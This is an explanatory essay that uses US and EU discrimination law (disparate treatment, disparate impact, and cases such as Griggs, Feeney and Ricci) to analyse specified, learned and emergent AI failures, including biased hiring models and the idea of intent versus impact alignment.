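# Intent and disparate impact as a way to understand designed and learned AI misbehavior

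## What does it mean to say that a harm was intended, designed or learned?

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and some others from disadvantaging people because of protected characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. In the United States it covers two kinds of wrong. A decision-maker may treat someone worse because of the trait, or may use a practice that never mentions the trait but disadvantages one group more without good justification. People who study AI failures make a similar-looking distinction. Some misbehavior follows from what developers wrote down, while some was never written down and comes from what a model learned in training or from several systems interacting.

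When software that ranks job applicants or sets credit limits harms one group more than another, a court may want to know whether anyone intended the harm, while an engineer wants to know where it came from. People can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to both.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. US law also calls it intentional discrimination, and the plaintiff has to prove a motive. The Supreme Court's *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) concerned a trucking company where 13 of the 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black or Spanish-surnamed. Justice Stewart called proof of motive critical in a footnote, but said courts can sometimes infer motive from the difference in treatment alone.

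In this doctrine, intent concerns the ground for a decision, so a decision-maker can have discriminatory intent even with good motives. New Haven, for example, threw out the results of two firefighter promotion exams because white candidates had outscored minority candidates and the city feared a lawsuit. A lower court found no discriminatory intent. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the city had acted because of race, "however well intentioned or benevolent" its aim might have seemed.

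Disparate impact is unjustified, disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face, whether or not anyone intended the harm. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives the example of a company that has a perfect estimate of how many hours each applicant will work over the next five years and accepts everyone above a cutoff. The rule doesn't mention sex or family, but it disadvantages people who are more likely to take the parental leave the company offers. Better prediction would not remove this disadvantage, because the estimates are already perfect.

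Whether a company could defend such a rule depends on tests that courts have developed since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) says that disparate impact has been the cornerstone of US fair lending law for decades, but also notes the current administration's growing skepticism toward it. A plaintiff can bring claims of both intentional discrimination and disparate impact on the same facts.

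### How a model gets its behavior

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters, and no programmer types those numbers in. Suppose an employer has records of n past applicants. For each applicant the record holds the application, x, and what happened, y (say, 1 for hired and 0 for rejected). The model f makes a guess f(x), and a loss function puts a number on how wrong the guess is. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss small:

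average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

That average is the objective. People choose the records, the loss and the outcome to predict, and the search determines everything else. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) calls the algorithm that runs the search the "trainer" and the algorithm it produces, which scores applicants, the "screener". A person can read every line of the trainer and still not know whom the screener will reject.

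In reinforcement learning, a reward replaces the recorded answer. The system acts, a scoring procedure returns a number, and training makes high-scoring kinds of action more frequent. Developers typically train chat assistants with both methods, first to predict text and then to produce answers that score highly.

A model generalizes when its performance on training examples carries over to new cases. The usual mathematical guarantees of this assume that the new cases come from the same population as the old ones. When they don't, which engineers call distribution shift, a low training loss is weak evidence of how the model will perform on them. Even without a shift, a low loss means only that the model's predictions match the records. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes this criticism of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant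 will reoffend. COMPAS does not use race, but the paper argues that race enters indirectly, through the choice of outcome variable. A proxy is an outcome that stands in for the thing people care about because the two are correlated, or an input that stands in for a protected characteristic.

With these pieces in place, the technical vocabulary is short:

- A specified failure is misbehavior that follows from a rule, objective or instruction that people wrote.
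- A learned failure comes from what a model acquired in training and that no one wrote down.
- An emergent failure is not traceable to one written rule or trained task. It arises when a model generalizes far more broadly than its training task, or when systems interact.

### One hiring gap, three histories

In an invented example, 1,000 equally qualified job seekers are split evenly between groups A and B, which differ in a protected characteristic. Employers interview 200 people from group A and 120 from group B, so the interview rates are 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 percentage points. According to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), this difference in rates is the typical US measure of disparate impact in hiring, lending and leasing. Real disputes rarely involve equally qualified groups.

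Suppose a programmer writes a rule that sets a higher passing score for group B. The resulting gap between groups comes from a line of code that anyone with access can read, so the failure is specified.

The employer trained a model on its past hires. Managers had tended to pick people with unbroken employment records, so the model learned to score those records highly. Among these job seekers, 200 people in group A and 120 in group B have such a record. Unbroken employment is therefore a proxy for group membership, even though no one gave the model information about groups. This is a learned failure, although a person chose to have the model predict whom the employer had hired before.

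The employer's online job ad competes with an ad for household goods. The employer bids on everyone. The other advertiser bids only on likely buyers, who make up 20% of group A and 52% of group B, and it always outbids the employer for them. With 500 people in each group, 400 in group A and 240 in group B see the job ad. All of them apply, and a screener that passes half the applicants from each group sends on 200 from group A and 120 from group B. The failure is emergent because the employer's bids and the screener treat both groups alike, and the other advertiser was only trying to sell household goods.

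Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove the theorem behind the auction story in *Fairness Under Composition*. They call a decision rule individually fair if people who are similar for the task get similar chances. In the simplest case, an advertiser with priority bids on person u with probability p and the job advertiser bids on u with probability q, so u sees the job ad with probability (1 − p) × q. Two people equally suited to the job have the same q, but if the priority advertiser bids on them with different probabilities, their chances of seeing the job ad also differ. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with nontrivial standards of similarity, there are rules that are fair on their own but unfair when the tasks compete, whatever the tie-breaking method. They concede that it is debatable whether household-goods advertisers are being fair when they bid more for women's attention than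 for men's.

An experiment with Google ads shows how hard it can be to tell such histories apart. Datta and colleagues set up 1,000 fresh browser sessions, randomly set the gender in Google's ad preferences to male or female, and had every session visit the same employment websites. Google then showed a career-change ad 1,816 times to the "male" sessions and 311 times to the "female" ones. A Stanford AI Lab blog post presents this as evidence that advertising models use gender directly. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the experimenters took no position on whether an advertiser or the platform had discriminated, or whether competition between ads had caused the difference. The more cautious reading seems right, because random assignment shows that the gender setting changed which ads appeared, but not whose choice, if anyone's, produced the change.

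### Origin is one question, intention another

Knowing which of the three histories led to a harm doesn't settle whether anyone intended it. Suppose the programmer had written "reject anyone with a gap in employment of more than six months", thinking only about reliability. The failure is still specified, since the rule is in the code, but nobody set out to treat group B worse. If instead the employer knew that its former managers had avoided group B, and trained on their decisions for exactly that reason, the discrimination would be deliberate even though the system learned it.

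Kleinberg and colleagues describe the legal task as attributing a gap between groups to its sources. The gap might come from a screening rule that takes account of the protected characteristic, from the objective, from the inputs, from a rule that optimizes badly, or from differences between the groups that predate the process. Identifying the source doesn't settle what anybody wanted, though records of who chose the objective, and what they knew at the time, would be good evidence of that.

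Asking about intention also requires saying whose. There are three candidates.

The developer builds and trains the system. Kleinberg and colleagues look for human bias mainly in the developer's choice of outcome, inputs and training sample. Companies often resist being seen in this role. *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending class action, alleges that Workday's hiring tools have a disparate impact on applicants by race and age, among other grounds. *Operational Agency* (2026) uses the case to illustrate the "neutral vendor" puzzle of how to apportion liability to a developer that claims to be a passive toolmaker.

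The deployer, which is the party that uses the system (the employer in the hiring example), may know things that the developer doesn't, such as who gets interviews month after month. Knowledge can also be divided within one firm. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) reports that many financial institutions completely separate the staff who build credit models from the staff who check them for bias, partly to manage a perceived tension between the two legal doctrines. The person who wrote the objective may then not be the person who has seen the gap, which makes it hard to say what the company intended.

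Whether the model itself can intend a harm is contested. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2019 that an algorithm, unlike a human being, has "no ulterior motives", which is hard to dispute for the screening algorithms they had in mind. But a system without motives can still make decisions that depend on a protected characteristic. The Stanford AI Lab post gives an extreme case, in which a bank's model predicts customers' incomes from gender alone. If men in the data average $60,000 and women $50,000, guessing $55,000 for everybody misses both averages by $5,000, while separate guesses miss neither. Training to reduce error therefore produces a model that treats men and women differently. Gender directly causes the difference, even though the model's parameters contain no prejudice. It is harder to say whether newer systems, which plan and write out reasons, could have intentions of their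 own.

### Intent alignment and impact alignment

Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to act as people want, often talk as if a model could have intentions. Their closest equivalent to the legal distinction between intent and disparate impact is the distinction between intent alignment and impact alignment.

The researcher Paul Christiano's term "intent alignment" describes a system that is "trying to do what we want it to do" (AXRP podcast interview, 2021). The definition concerns the system's motive, not its knowledge or skill. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, and it is still aligned even though the operator prefers oranges. Christiano has also acknowledged that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system, and warned against inferring the motive from the training objective alone. Evolution optimized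 humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that reproductive fitness is what people want.

This deliberately leaves out results, and it considers no one except the operator. An agent that screens out group B for a bigoted employer is trying to do what its operator wants, so it passes the test even though a court would call its conduct disparate treatment.

Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) defines an agent as impact aligned if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. This loosely resembles disparate impact, since the definition doesn't depend on why a bad action happened. But it doesn't require a comparison between groups, and it has no stage at which someone may justify the harm. The comparison matters a lot in the hiring example, where 380 people in group B and 300 in group A get no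 interview. Each rejection need not look bad on its own, because the wrong is visible only when someone compares the totals for the two groups.

Hubinger also has his own definition of intent alignment, which avoids the word "trying". A system is intent aligned if it would be impact aligned when pursuing, without mistakes, the goal its behavior appears to pursue. A system can fail to be intent aligned because people trained it on a bad objective, such as maximizing paperclips, or because it acquired a different objective from the one they trained it on, as in experiments on goal misgeneralization. This distinction is close to the one between specified and learned failures.

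For Hubinger, competence separates intent from impact. He holds that a system with a good goal that pursues it effectively, even in unfamiliar situations, will do nothing we would judge bad. A reviewer of the post doubted this, citing a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. It isn't obvious what competence the researcher lacks. The auction creates a similar difficulty. The screener could have an unobjectionable goal and pursue it flawlessly, and group B would still get 80 fewer interviews. Hubinger's definitions don't account for this gap because they assess one agent at a time, and the gap can't be attributed to any single agent.

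## How do courts tell intentional discrimination from disparate impact?

American courts have several tests for intent, each built around the facts of a past case, and a separate test for disparate impact, under which the employer's motive hardly matters. Many of these tests come from cases on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination. In the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2*, one clause forbids employers to refuse to hire people, or otherwise discriminate against them, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A second forbids them to limit or classify employees and applicants in ways that tend to deprive people of opportunities because of the same traits. The 1964 text didn't mention disparate impact, but in 1971 the Supreme Court read the second clause to cover it.

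### Finding the motive behind one decision

In 1964 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, during a general workforce cut. Green protested that the layoff and the company's hiring were racially motivated. He and other activists stalled their cars on the main roads to the company's St. Louis plant at the morning shift change, and he pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. When the company advertised for mechanics the next summer, Green applied, but it rejected him, citing the stall-in and a later protest at which someone had chained an office building's front door shut.

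The company denied that race had anything to do with it. For disputes like this, the Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) established an order of proof:

1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for an open job, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer states a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason for the rejection.
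3. The applicant gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext, meaning a stated reason that is not the real one.

The initial showing is easy to make. It rules out the most ordinary explanations for a rejection, such as that the applicant was unqualified or the job was not open. Green met it easily, since the company called his past work satisfactory. The company's reason was also sufficient, because Title VII does not require an employer to rehire someone who deliberately blocked the roads to its plant. The remaining question, which Green lost at the retrial, was whether that reason was a pretext for discrimination. The Supreme Court had said the most useful evidence of pretext would be that white employees had done something equally serious and kept their jobs. Green could also point to the company's earlier treatment of him, its reaction to his lawful protests, and statistics on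 its workforce, though the Court cautioned in a footnote that general figures may not settle why the company rejected a particular applicant.

The Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) held that at the middle step the employer need only explain its reasons clearly, without proving that they were the true ones. The burden of persuading the court stays with the applicant throughout. In the Supreme Court's *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge did not believe the reasons a halfway house gave for firing a Black supervisor. The judge still ruled for the employer, because the campaign against the supervisor might have been personal and not racial, and five justices agreed that he could. Justice Souter objected in dissent that this rewards employers who lie about their reasons. It does, but the majority had a point, since a false reason shows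 only that the employer is hiding something, not necessarily discrimination.

In 2025 the Court ruled in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of majority groups do not face a heavier burden than anyone else. Since 1991, the U.S. Code has also let an employee prove discrimination by showing that a protected trait was "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it.

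### Unequal treatment without malice

Courts use the *McDonnell Douglas* steps to uncover an employer's hidden reason for a decision. They do not need those steps when the employer's rule explicitly refers to a protected trait, and good intentions do not excuse such a rule.

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required female employees to pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than men on the same salary, because women live longer on average and so collect more monthly payments. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that the generalization was true but still found sex discrimination. Title VII protects individuals, and many of the women who paid the higher contribution would not live as long as the average man. With equal contributions, men would pay the same as women and collect less on average. The Court said in a footnote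 that this would not give men a winning disparate-impact claim, since even a completely neutral practice will affect some group more than another.

Under *Manhart*, treating people differently by gender can still be discrimination even when the statistics behind it are accurate. The bank model predicted income from gender, just as the department's actuaries predicted lifespan from it. A different statute governs lending, but an employer that set salaries this way would have the same legal problem as the department.

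In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery manufacturer that wanted to protect fetuses had barred women from jobs with high lead exposure unless they could document that they were infertile. A court of appeals treated the policy as neutral and upheld it under the business necessity standard used in disparate-impact cases. The Supreme Court reversed because the policy classified workers by sex. The company placed no such limit on fertile men, although there was evidence that lead could harm their children as well. The Department of Justice's *Title VI Legal Manual* quotes the case for the rule that intentional discrimination depends on the "explicit terms of the discrimination", whatever the employer's reason for adopting them.

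The label changed which defenses the company could use. Under the U.S. Code, business necessity is not a defense to a claim of intentional discrimination. An employer that openly selects by sex must show that sex is a bona fide occupational qualification, meaning one reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. Johnson Controls could not show that, because fertile women made batteries as well as anyone else. The statute has no such exception for race.

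A county in Georgia fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare worker, after he joined a gay softball league. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Gorsuch applied the but-for test, which means changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Two employees, a man and a woman, might both be attracted to men and otherwise be alike in every way that matters to the employer. If the employer fires only the man, his sex is a but-for cause of the firing. It needn't be the only or main cause, and the employer needn't be hostile to men.

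Justice Alito's dissent and the majority both applied a counterfactual test, but they got opposite results because they held different things constant. The dissent held homosexuality constant by comparing a gay man with a lesbian, and reasoned that an employer who fires both treats the sexes alike. The majority held attraction to men constant, and answered that such an employer discriminates against each of them because of sex and that firing both is no defense.

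Alito also imagined an employer that rejects gay applicants without ever learning their sex. Gorsuch replied with an application form that has a single box for anyone who is "either black or Catholic". An employer that rejects everyone who ticks it still breaks the law, even if it never learns which applicants are which. A decision-maker can therefore be liable without knowing an individual's trait. But that box can't be defined without mentioning race or religion, and most proxies are less closely tied to the trait. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old shortly before he reached the ten years of service at which his pension would vest. The Court held that acting on years of service is not the same as acting on age, although the two are correlated. It left open the case of an employer that targets people with long service because it assumes they are old.

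### *Griggs* and the three steps of the 1991 Act

Before Title VII took effect, Duke Power openly restricted Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other departments. In 1965 it dropped that policy and began requiring a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new hires who wanted to work outside Labor.

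Duke Power's diploma and test requirements applied to everyone. The Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) relied on 1960 census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well and win promotions. A company vice president testified that the company thought the requirements would improve the workforce, but nobody had seriously studied whether they predicted job performance.

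The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose despite the suspicious date of the tests, and the company had been paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court did not overturn that finding but still ruled against Duke Power. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intent does not redeem tests that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to ability to do the job. If a practice excludes Black workers and the employer cannot show that it relates to job performance, the practice is unlawful. Employers may still use tests that measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract." Burger added that Congress did not require anyone to prefer a less qualified applicant over a better qualified one because of minority origins.

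The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote the theory into the statute. As it now stands in the U.S. Code, a claim goes like this:

1. The applicant must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. If the parts of the process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. It can skip this if it demonstrates that the practice does not cause the disparity.
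3. The applicant can still win by demonstrating a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt.

Courts have used several statistical measures to decide how large a disparity has to be. The political fight was over the employer's burden. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about salmon canneries in Alaska, the Supreme Court held that an employer need only produce evidence of a business justification, and that the workers had to persuade the court it was inadequate. Congress shifted the burden of persuasion to the employer by using the word "demonstrates", which Title VII defines to include that burden. It also restored the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided.

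The disparate impact test looks a lot like *McDonnell Douglas*. Both have three steps, and the employer responds at the second, which is where they differ most. An employer accused of intentional discrimination has to offer a reason, and even a poor business reason is enough if it is the real one, while an employer accused of disparate impact has to prove that its reason is a good one. The penalties for disparate impact are lighter, because Congress made compensatory and punitive damages available only for intentional discrimination.

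Another provision of the 1991 Act limits how an employer can remove a disparity. It forbids adjusting test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can change a biased test, but it can't add ten points to group B's scores. *Ricci*, the case about New Haven's firefighter exams, showed how hard it can be to comply with the prohibitions on both intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

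### Why the Constitution reaches only purpose

Title VII is a statute that binds both private and public employers. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies only to governments, but it covers everything they do. In the early 1970s, Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., challenged a written test of verbal skill that Black candidates failed about four times as often as white ones. Title VII did not cover the force when they sued, so they relied on the Constitution, and a court of appeals applied *Griggs* to their constitutional claim.

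In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court refused to extend the disparate-impact theory from Title VII to the Constitution. Justice White noted that taxes, welfare rules, licensing requirements and bus fares often weigh more heavily on the poor, and therefore on the average Black person more than the average white person. If disparate impact alone were enough to put a law in doubt, courts would have to examine a very large part of what government does. White left it to legislatures to extend the theory to particular fields. This is a good argument about the role of judges, but it does not show that the disparities are harmless, and White did not claim that it did. Some lawyers now want to remove the theory from Title VII as well. Morenoff (2026), an advocate, argues that the Justice Department's constitutional analysis of Title VII fails to reconcile its text with any continued disparate-impact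 liability.

If impact isn't enough, someone who sues a government has to prove its purpose, even though many people take part in its decisions. The Supreme Court case *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) concerned a Chicago suburb of 64,000 residents, 27 of them Black. A nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 subsidized apartments there, on land zoned for single-family houses. The housing would probably have been racially integrated. The village board voted six to one against rezoning the land.

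Justice Powell listed the kinds of circumstantial evidence that a court should look at:

- whether the decision weighs more heavily on one race
- the historical background, especially earlier decisions made for bad reasons
- the sequence of events that led to the decision
- departures from the usual procedure, or from the considerations that usually decide such matters
- minutes, reports and statements by the decision-makers

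The decision arguably had a disparate impact, since minorities made up 18% of the area's population but 40% of the people whose incomes made them eligible for the apartments. Almost all the other evidence favored the village. It had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959, and it followed its normal procedure, with two extra hearings partly for the developer's benefit. The minutes were nearly all about zoning. Some of the residents who spoke against the project may well have been hostile to minorities, but the trial court did not think this had motivated the board. The Supreme Court called it "curious" that nobody had asked the village's own planner for an opinion, but the developer had not shown what part the planner usually played.

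The developer had to prove that racial purpose was a motivating factor in the village's decision, but not that it was the only or main one. If the developer had proved this, the village could still have won by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. The developer didn't prove it, so the constitutional claim failed. The justices sent the Fair Housing Act claim back to the court of appeals, which held that a town can sometimes violate the Act through discriminatory effect alone. The refusal to rezone therefore might still have violated the Act, even though it was constitutional.

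Plaintiffs can win cases on the *Arlington Heights* model. The Department of Justice manual describes a 2016 decision on a North Carolina election law. The legislature had requested data on voting practices, and the data showed which ones Black voters used disproportionately. The legislature then restricted all of those practices and no others. The trial judge considered each piece of evidence separately and found no discriminatory intent, but the court of appeals considered the evidence as a whole and found that the legislature had intended to discriminate.

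Decision-makers can know whom a policy will hurt and still adopt it for another reason. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the state ranked every qualifying veteran above every qualifying nonveteran for civil service jobs, and fewer than 2% of its veterans were women. Helen Feeney got the second-highest score on one exam but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. No legislator could have missed the effect on women. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, notes that even the trial court accepted that the state had not enacted the preference to give men an advantage.

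The Supreme Court upheld the preference by seven votes to two. Justice Stewart wrote that discriminatory purpose means more than awareness of consequences. The decision-maker must have chosen or reaffirmed a course of action at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its adverse effects on a group. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought that when a foreseeable effect is this lopsided, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in its choice.

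Foresight still counts as evidence of intent. The Department of Justice manual gives the example of a rule by the NCAA, which runs American college sports, that raised the academic standard for athletic scholarships. The NCAA knew that fewer Black athletes would qualify, and it adopted the rule to promote higher academic standards among Black athletes. A court of appeals allowed a claim of intentional discrimination to go ahead. Although the motive was arguably kinder than indifference, the effect on Black athletes was part of the plan. The Massachusetts legislature, by contrast, would presumably have been just as happy with its law if half of all veterans had been women. The best way to apply Stewart's distinction seems to be to ask whether the decision-maker would have wanted the policy just as much without the effect on the group.

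### Direct and indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

European law draws a similar distinction. Direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, is treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, is applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. But a European court can find direct discrimination without finding anything an American lawyer would call a motive.

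Mr. James and his wife, both 61, went swimming at a pool run by Eastleigh Borough Council. She got in free and he paid 75 pence, because the council waived the charge for people who had reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. The court of appeal thought this was at most indirect discrimination, because the council wanted to help pensioners. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords held by three to two that the council's aim was irrelevant and the discrimination was direct, because Mr. James would have received the same treatment as his wife but for his sex. The council's rule didn't mention sex, but the pension age it used depended on sex.

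When a rule has no built-in difference between groups, as with an interviewer's low marks for a candidate, British judges ask why the decision-maker acted as they did. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords held that the reason can be racial even if the decision-maker was not conscious of it, so the tribunal does not need to find a wish to discriminate.

The EU's Court of Justice took much the same view in *Dekker* (1990). A Dutch training center rejected its best applicant because she was pregnant and its insurer would not reimburse her pay during maternity leave. The court held that this was direct sex discrimination, whatever the financial reason, because only women can be refused a job for pregnancy. It did not require proof of fault. *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986) concerned indirect discrimination by a department store that excluded part-time workers from its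 pension scheme. It established that an employer must show a real business need and a measure that is appropriate and necessary to meet it.

The burden of proof also differs. Once a claimant in the EU or Britain has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Under *Burdine*, an American employer only has to explain its decision. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to explain why a neutral rule puts their group at a disadvantage. Older and minority civil servants had failed a test required for promotion more often than other candidates, and nobody could say why.

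### Taking the hiring gap to court

The hypothetical employer interviewed 40% of group A and 24% of group B, all equally qualified. Suppose group B is defined by race or sex, so Title VII applies.

If a programmer set a higher passing score for group B, the case is simple. The code expressly classifies applicants by group, the statute forbids different cutoffs for different groups, and business necessity is no defense. The applicant does not have to prove that anyone disliked group B.

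The model trained on past hires is harder to challenge as disparate treatment. A rejected applicant from group B can show that she was qualified and that the employer went on interviewing other people. The employer replies that the model scored her low because of a gap in her employment record. To show pretext, she would look for people in group A who had similar gaps and got interviews, but there are none, because the screener rejected everyone with a gap. Her claim also fails the but-for test, because she still would not have gotten an interview if she had belonged to group A and had the same record.

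She would do better with the kinds of evidence listed in *Arlington Heights*, such as who decided that the model should imitate the old managers, whether that person knew how those managers had chosen, and whether the company skipped its usual checks before using the model. Emails might show that somebody picked the training data to keep group B out, which would be intentional discrimination. If they show only that the company saw the 16-point gap after a month and kept the model because it saved time, *Feeney* suggests that this is not intentional discrimination, though the company's knowledge of the gap would count as evidence of intent.

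Under the 1991 Act she can leave all that aside. She identifies the screener as the practice she is challenging and shows the interview rates. If nobody can separate the effects of the model's inputs, she can ask the court to treat the whole model as one practice. The employer must then prove that the scores are job related. It would need evidence that unbroken employment predicts something about how applicants would do the job, which would be hard to find when all 1,000 are equally qualified. Showing that the model accurately predicts whom the old managers would have hired isn't enough, because that only describes the managers' choices.

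Suppose the employer succeeds anyway by showing that people without gaps stay longer. She might then have an expert retrain the model on how long past employees stayed, leaving out employment gaps. Suppose the new model predicts length of stay just as well, and the same 320 interviews now go to 170 people in group A and 150 in group B, for rates of 34% and 30%. The employer would then lose if it refused to switch to the new model.

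In the auction story, the employer could show that its screener passed half the applicants from each group, and a practice that doesn't cause the disparity needs no justification. People in group B who never saw the job ad would have to name the employer's way of advertising as the particular practice they are challenging, and prove that it caused the gap even though the employer bid for everyone on the same terms.

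## Is an unequal outcome a wrong in itself or only evidence of intent?

An employer can lose a disparate-impact case even though nobody there meant any harm, and lawyers disagree about why it should. Some think an unjustified barrier wrongs the people it keeps out, whatever anyone intended. Others think the disparity matters only because it can reveal an employer's hidden motive. Neither side thinks a gap between groups is unlawful by itself, since even under *Griggs* an employer can keep a practice it shows to be job related. In 2026 the US Justice Department adopted the second view, which would make disparate-impact cases much harder to win.

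### The case for each reading

A Black worker at Duke Power who had no diploma lost the chance of a better-paid job, whether or not the company wanted to hold him back. No one could show that the diploma rule got the company better workers, so no proven benefit offset his loss. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation."

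*Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reading matters more as AI spreads. It describes a lender whose model predicts which borrowers will default. Race is not an input, but the model learns that people who shop at certain stores, use certain banks or live in certain neighborhoods default more often. Those facts predict default partly because segregation and unequal inheritance have tied them to race. The model does what its developers built it to do, and a court that looked only for a discriminatory motive would find none.

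Critics object that this reading covers almost everything. The US consumer protection agency's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* cites an offer by the legal scholar Gail Heriot. She will give $10,000 to the favorite charity of anyone who shows her a job qualification that mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and so far she hasn't had to pay.

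Heriot's offer is a good reason not to treat an unequal outcome as proof of wrongdoing, but the law already lets employers justify their requirements. Her allies answer that justifying a requirement costs too much. Federal guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of study showing that a test predicts job performance. An employer might find it cheaper to hire by race to equalize its outcomes.

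Banks and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and equality may conflict. Barriers like Duke Power's made hiring both less accurate and less equal, so removing them improved both. But an accurate model may pick up real differences that past inequality produced, and better prediction could then widen the gap between groups. The company would have a justification, and the barrier would not obviously still be wrong. They call for a new way to weigh accuracy against disparity but don't propose one.

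On the second reading, an unequal outcome matters only as evidence of intent, which is useful because employers rarely admit to a bad motive. Suppose that 100 employers use a test that excludes many Black applicants, and 10 of them want that effect. Each employer is offered another test that works as well, costs the same and excludes fewer people. Nine of the 10 refuse it, and so do nine of the other 90, out of inertia, so half of those who refuse have a bad motive. If the new test cost much more, 54 of the 90 might refuse it, and only 9 of the 63 who refuse, or 14%, would have a bad motive. These numbers are invented, but they show why an unequal outcome can be stronger evidence of intent when the employer has refused an equally good alternative that costs no more.

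Part of the appeal of the first reading is also that a court can remove a barrier without deciding whether anyone is a bigot. The FTC worries that disparate-impact claims brand people as racists without evidence of what they intended, but a plaintiff doesn't have to accuse anyone of racism to bring such a claim.

The evidence reading doesn't fit *Griggs* well, because Duke Power lost despite the finding that it had no discriminatory purpose. Defenders of the reading reply that the finding was doubtful, given the company's history. They may be right, but the Supreme Court let the finding stand. The reading also fits poorly with the 1991 Act. If losing a disparate-impact case meant that an employer had probably discriminated on purpose, it would be odd for Congress to have made the penalties lighter than those for intentional discrimination. The first reading seems to be the better account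 of the statute, although that doesn't settle whether the statute, read that way, is constitutional.

### *Ricci* and the trouble with correcting a disparity

New Haven risked a lawsuit whatever it did with its firefighter exam results. If it used them, Black candidates could sue for disparate impact. The city threw them out, and white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued for disparate treatment.

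In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court held that an employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides the gap in scores, New Haven needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally good alternative, and it didn't have any.

The majority decided the case under Title VII and left the constitutional question open. Justice Scalia, writing only for himself, thought the Court would have to face that question eventually, and he predicted a "war" between disparate impact and equal protection. He argued that disparate-impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales" because employers have to look at the racial results of their policies and make decisions because of them. In his view, if the government may not discriminate by race, it may not require employers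 to do so either.

Developers who retrain a model can face the same problem as New Haven. Banks and colleagues imagine an employer that tests a screening model and finds that it selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants. The employer retrains it on reweighted data, or adopts another model with a smaller gap and somewhat lower accuracy. Under the reasoning in *Ricci*, a court could treat either step as racial discrimination. The original model may have relied on proxies for race, but nobody considered race until the employer tried to narrow the gap. A court that objects only to people's racial purposes could therefore allow the original disparity but forbid the employer's attempt to reduce it.

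In the hiring example, the employer could replace a screener that gave 200 interviews to group A and 120 to group B with one that gives 170 and 150. It might switch because the old model imitated former managers and the new one predicts how long people stay. That reason would apply even if the old model had favored group B. Or the employer might train 20 models and pick one for its smaller gap, perhaps ending up with identical code. People in group A who lost interviews could then say that the employer acted because of their group.

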